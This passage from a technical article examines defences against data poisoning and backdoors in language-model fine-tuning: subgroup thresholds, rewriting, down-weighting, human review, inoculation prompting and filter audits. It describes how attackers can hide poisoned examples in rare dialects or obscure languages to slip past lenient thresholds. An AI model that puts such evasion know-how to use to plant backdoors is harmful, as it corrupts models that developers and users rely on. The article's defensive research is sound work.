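RFC kept accuracy within about two points of an undefended classifier on clean data, and lowered it by 0.6 points when there was no poison. In an earlier test with 10% poison recorded as women, a nearest-neighbour filter that ignored subgroups lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 65.5%. The main results don't include how many clean records each filter deleted, so it is unclear how much of this loss was collateral damage.

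A theorem in the paper helps to explain why splitting the data works. Suppose clean records outnumber poisoned ones K to 1 in one part of the data, and the centres of the two are γ standard deviations apart. The poisoned records then have the higher average squared score if

γ² > (K + 1)² / (K − 1)

With 100 poisoned examples among 99,900 clean ones, γ has to be about 32. If the same 100 are compared only with a subgroup of 4,900 clean examples, a γ of 7.2 is enough, because poison makes up a larger share of the subgroup and so contributes more to its variation. But the distance is now measured from the subgroup's own centre, which may be much closer to the poison.

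The second dataset, COMPAS, has records of defendants in three racial groups. Under the stronger attacks, RFC had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, in nine of ten tests, but it narrowly missed the fairness target in six. Xu and colleagues planted no poison among the Hispanic defendants because that group was much smaller than the others, so the experiment does not test poison within a small group, the case that matters most for rare subgroups.

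RFC would take a lot of compute for a language model, because 20 subgroups with two proposed sets each require 40 fine-tuning runs per round. RFC would also miss many backdoors, which can happen with any filter tuned on clean validation questions.

### One threshold for each group

The invented dataset with 95,000 common examples, 4,900 rare valid ones and 100 poisoned ones shows both the benefit and the danger. Its single threshold of 2.0 is 3.33 standard deviations above the common group's mean loss. The defender could instead set a threshold 3.33 standard deviations above each group's own mean, which gives 2.0 for the common group and 3.33 for the rare one. A third option is to flag an equal share of each group, which is 2.56% in the table to keep the total number of deletions the same as under the single threshold.

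| Rule | Common examples deleted | Rare valid examples deleted | Poison caught if it sits in the common group | Poison caught if it sits in the rare group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 41 | 2,450 | 69 | 69 |
| Same distance above each group's mean | 41 | 2 | 69 | fewer than 1 |
| Same share of each group | 2,340 to 2,430 | 121 to 125 | 94 | 7 |

If the poison is in the common group, the group-relative threshold catches as much of it and deletes 43 clean examples instead of 2,491, which raises precision from 2.7% to about 62%. But if the poison is in the rare group, the filter finds almost none of it, because a loss of 2.2 is normal in that group.

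An attacker can often choose which group the poisoned examples fall into. Poisoned examples written in a minority dialect, or attached to problems in an obscure programming language, get the lenient threshold meant for legitimate examples of that kind. A defender who uses group-relative thresholds therefore needs some other check on the groups with lenient thresholds.

### Missing labels and small groups

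Group-relative thresholds require the developer to know each example's group. Source names and language tags often identify the group, but dialects and skills usually have no labels. Shekhar and colleagues predicted the dialect of each tweet with a language model and assigned a label only when its probability exceeded 70%. This threshold leaves out tweets with only a few dialect features.

Mistakes in these labels bring the original problem back. Suppose the developer's labeller marks 30% of the rare examples in the invented dataset as common. The high losses of these examples widen the spread of the common group and raise its threshold to about 2.1, but the filter still deletes about 590 of the 1,470 mislabelled examples.

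Very small groups pose a different problem, because no score in a group of n examples can lie more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the group's mean. A threshold of 3.33 standard deviations therefore never flags anything in a group of 13 or fewer, even if some of the examples are poisoned. Setting thresholds from clean reference examples avoids estimating the spread, but limiting false positives to 1% in each subgroup then requires at least 99 clean examples from each.

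Combining attributes quickly produces small groups. P and Abraham give the example of 200 nationalities and ten ethnicities, which make 2,000 combinations, when a detector may flag only a few hundred people. With a quota for each combination, most would get no flags, however extreme their members' scores. Combinations of language, skill and source in a post-training mix would have the same problem, and an attacker could hide examples in any combination that got no flags. Treating each attribute separately avoids this, but a filter could then treat Portuguese and chemistry fairly overall while deleting most of the chemistry questions in Portuguese.

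### Rewriting suspect examples

*CoachLM* trained a model on experts' corrections to Alpaca, then used it to revise the rest of the dataset. *Seed-Coder* similarly had a model correct code that failed its tests. Both methods were designed to fix poor-quality data, though, and not to defend against an attacker.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) defends against poisoned data by rewriting the whole dataset before fine-tuning, so it doesn't need to detect the poisoned examples. For each training example, the system retrieves the most similar examples from a collection that it treats as safe. A model with 8 billion parameters then rewrites the training example, using the safe ones as a guide.

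They fine-tuned four models on data with each of five backdoors. The attack success rate averaged 74.6% without a defence, 40.2% when the rewriter worked from safety instructions alone, and 30.7% when it also had the safe examples. The defence also helped against harmful examples with no trigger. When 2% of a 5,000-example dataset was harmful, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 72.0%, but only to 33.4% if the data was rewritten first. These are large reductions, but the attacks still worked about a third of the time.

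Rewriting modestly increased the total time for preparing the data, training and testing, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes in one test. To check whether rewriting made models less capable, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen demonstrations. Average scores on seven general benchmarks stayed the same for one model and rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points for the others.

None of those benchmarks tests a dialect, a rare language or a writing style, the things rewriting is most likely to change. Rewriting will probably turn a question in African American Language into the standard English of the retrieved examples. The trained model then loses practice in understanding how the speaker phrased the request, and a count of deletions would miss this loss because the request is still in the data.

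This is hard to avoid, because a rewriter removes a Bible-style trigger by changing the style, and it would change a dialect in the same way. Halloran and Bhatt prove that, under their assumptions, the safe examples make a harmless output more likely, but a harmless output can still differ in meaning from the original. The rewriter may also replace a correct but unusual solution to a hard problem with a wrong conventional one.

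A developer could limit the damage by rewriting only the flagged examples and, for problems with checkable answers, accepting a new version only if its answer passes the same check as the original. Keeping the prompt and rewriting only the response would preserve dialect questions, but it would also preserve any trigger in the prompt, so a developer could do this where the prompt comes from a trusted source.

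### Less weight, or a human reader

A developer can also keep the flagged examples and reduce their influence. Instead of the plain sum of losses, training then minimises

Σ wᵢ · ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ), with wᵢ = 1 for ordinary examples and, say, 0.1 for flagged ones

In the invented dataset, the single threshold flags 2,450 rare examples and 69 poisoned ones. At a weight of 0.1, these count as 245 and about 7 examples. The 31 poisoned examples that the filter missed keep their full weight, so the poison counts as about 38 examples, compared with 31 after deletion. This may be worthwhile if the rare skill would otherwise disappear. But a model that trains for long enough may fit low-weight examples, so it could learn the attack along with the skill.

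A developer can also set suspect examples aside until a better scoring model is available, much as the Magistral developers returned to unsolved problems with a stronger model.

Human review costs more, but it can separate poisoned examples from unusual clean ones. If reading one example takes t minutes, the filter's precision is P, and the reader recognises a share h of the poison, then the time spent per poisoned example found is

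t / (P · h)

If a reader takes three minutes per example and never misses poison, the single threshold's 2.7% precision means almost two hours of reading for each poisoned example found, and 128 hours for all 2,560 flagged examples. With group-relative thresholds and poison in the common group, each find takes about five minutes. A clean-label attack increases the reading time per find because the reader mistakes most of the poison for clean data.

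Low precision makes poison expensive to find, but it also means that nearly every example the reader checks is a clean one that deletion would have lost. If reading an example costs Cr and losing a clean one costs Cc, reading is cheaper than deleting when

Cr < (1 − P) · Cc

This follows from the same reasoning as the cost rule for thresholds and assumes the reader makes no mistakes. Examples of a rare skill are therefore worth reading, but near-copies of common requests rarely are. Showing readers similar flagged examples together also helps, because an invitation to click a link looks harmless until the reader sees fifty identical ones.

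### Marking suspect data with a different prompt

A developer can also train on suspect data but label it as suspect. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then drops the instruction when people use the model. This is meant to teach the model to produce the behaviour only when instructed, not in general. For example, a dataset for teaching a model to answer in French might contain answers written entirely in capitals. Adding a request for capitals to each prompt should let the model learn to answer in French without the capitals.

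Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found that with this method the unwanted behaviour still appeared under ordinary prompts and the model learned less of the wanted behaviour. Their version, stratified inoculation prompting, adds the instruction only to examples that may contain the unwanted behaviour. A set of examples known to be clean, 5% of the data, gets a variety of ordinary prompts and is repeated to make up a quarter of the training run.

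They tested this with six combinations of model, wanted behaviour and unwanted behaviour. A grader rated the unwanted behaviour shown under ordinary prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaging their figures gives a rating of 53 when every example had the instruction, 35 when the clean 5% had ordinary prompts, and 22 when those examples were also repeated.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues then simulated a filter's mistakes by misplacing some examples. The table shows the change in average rating from the version with no mistakes, which scored 22.4.

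| Share misplaced | Bad examples treated as clean | Clean examples treated as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +7.3 | −0.7 |
| 25% | +21.4 | −1.5 |
| 50% | +36.5 | −2.3 |

Missed bad examples did far more harm than wrongly marked clean ones, even though at the 5% rate they took up only about 60 of the roughly 5,000 places in a training run, compared with about 187 for the wrongly marked ones. The wrong marks didn't weaken the wanted behaviour, even at the 50% rate. Deleting at a low threshold destroys rare clean data, but marking at a low threshold seems to do little harm, so the developer can mark anything doubtful and reserve ordinary prompts for examples that are almost certainly clean.

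Wrong marks would probably do more harm if they all fell on one subgroup. The experiment misplaced examples at random, but Dymkiewicz and colleagues warn that a real classifier may make systematic mistakes in particular areas. If a filter marks nearly every demonstration in a dialect, the model may learn to handle the dialect only when the instruction is present. In the French test, the rating for French was 0.53 out of 1 when every example had the instruction and 0.66 when the clean 5% had ordinary prompts. Keeping some verified examples of each subgroup unmarked should reduce this risk.

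The study also dealt with known unwanted behaviours rather than poison. The instruction has to name the behaviour, but a defender usually doesn't know what an attacker wants. The model still misbehaves when a prompt asks it to. In an extension, Dymkiewicz and colleagues tied the behaviour mostly to a secret password, which a developer could strip from users' messages. They didn't test whether an attacker's own trigger would still work on a model trained this way.

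### Auditing a filter before using it

If a team still plans to delete examples, it can measure the collateral damage first.

1. **Count deletions by subgroup.** Tag every example with its language, dialect, skill, source and difficulty before running the filter. Difficulty can be the share of attempts by a strong model that succeed. Then compare the deletion rate of each subgroup with the overall rate. Small subgroups need caution, since a filter that deletes none of 20 examples could still have a true deletion rate of up to 14%.
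2. **Read a random sample of the deletions.** Sample each subgroup separately, because a sample from the whole pool may contain almost nothing from the smallest ones. Mix in examples that the filter kept, and don't tell the readers which are which. The readers should know the subgroup, for instance as speakers of the dialect or users of the programming language. A hundred deletions per subgroup are enough to estimate the share of sound examples to within about ten percentage points.
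3. **Train a random-removal control.** Train models on the full, filtered and randomly reduced data to isolate the loss from selection. In the invented dataset, random deletion would remove about 125 of the rare examples, while the single threshold removes 2,450. The models should be close in size to the final one, and a few repeated runs help to separate the loss from chance.
4. **Compare subgroup results before and after.** Use at least 400 test questions for each subgroup that matters. An automatic grader may itself mark down a dialect, as the reward models in Mire and colleagues' tests did, so people who know the dialect should check some of its ratings.
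5. **Plant practice poison.** Put some in the common data and some in each protected subgroup, and measure recall separately. A subgroup with few deletions and almost no recall is a good hiding place for an attacker.

The first two steps need no training runs, so a team can do them for every candidate threshold and run the control only for the one it prefers. If a subgroup loses far more than the rest, the team can raise that subgroup's threshold or send its flagged examples for review. The team should repeat the counts whenever the data mix changes, because a source's deletion rate can depend on the data around it, as it did in *TraceGuard*.
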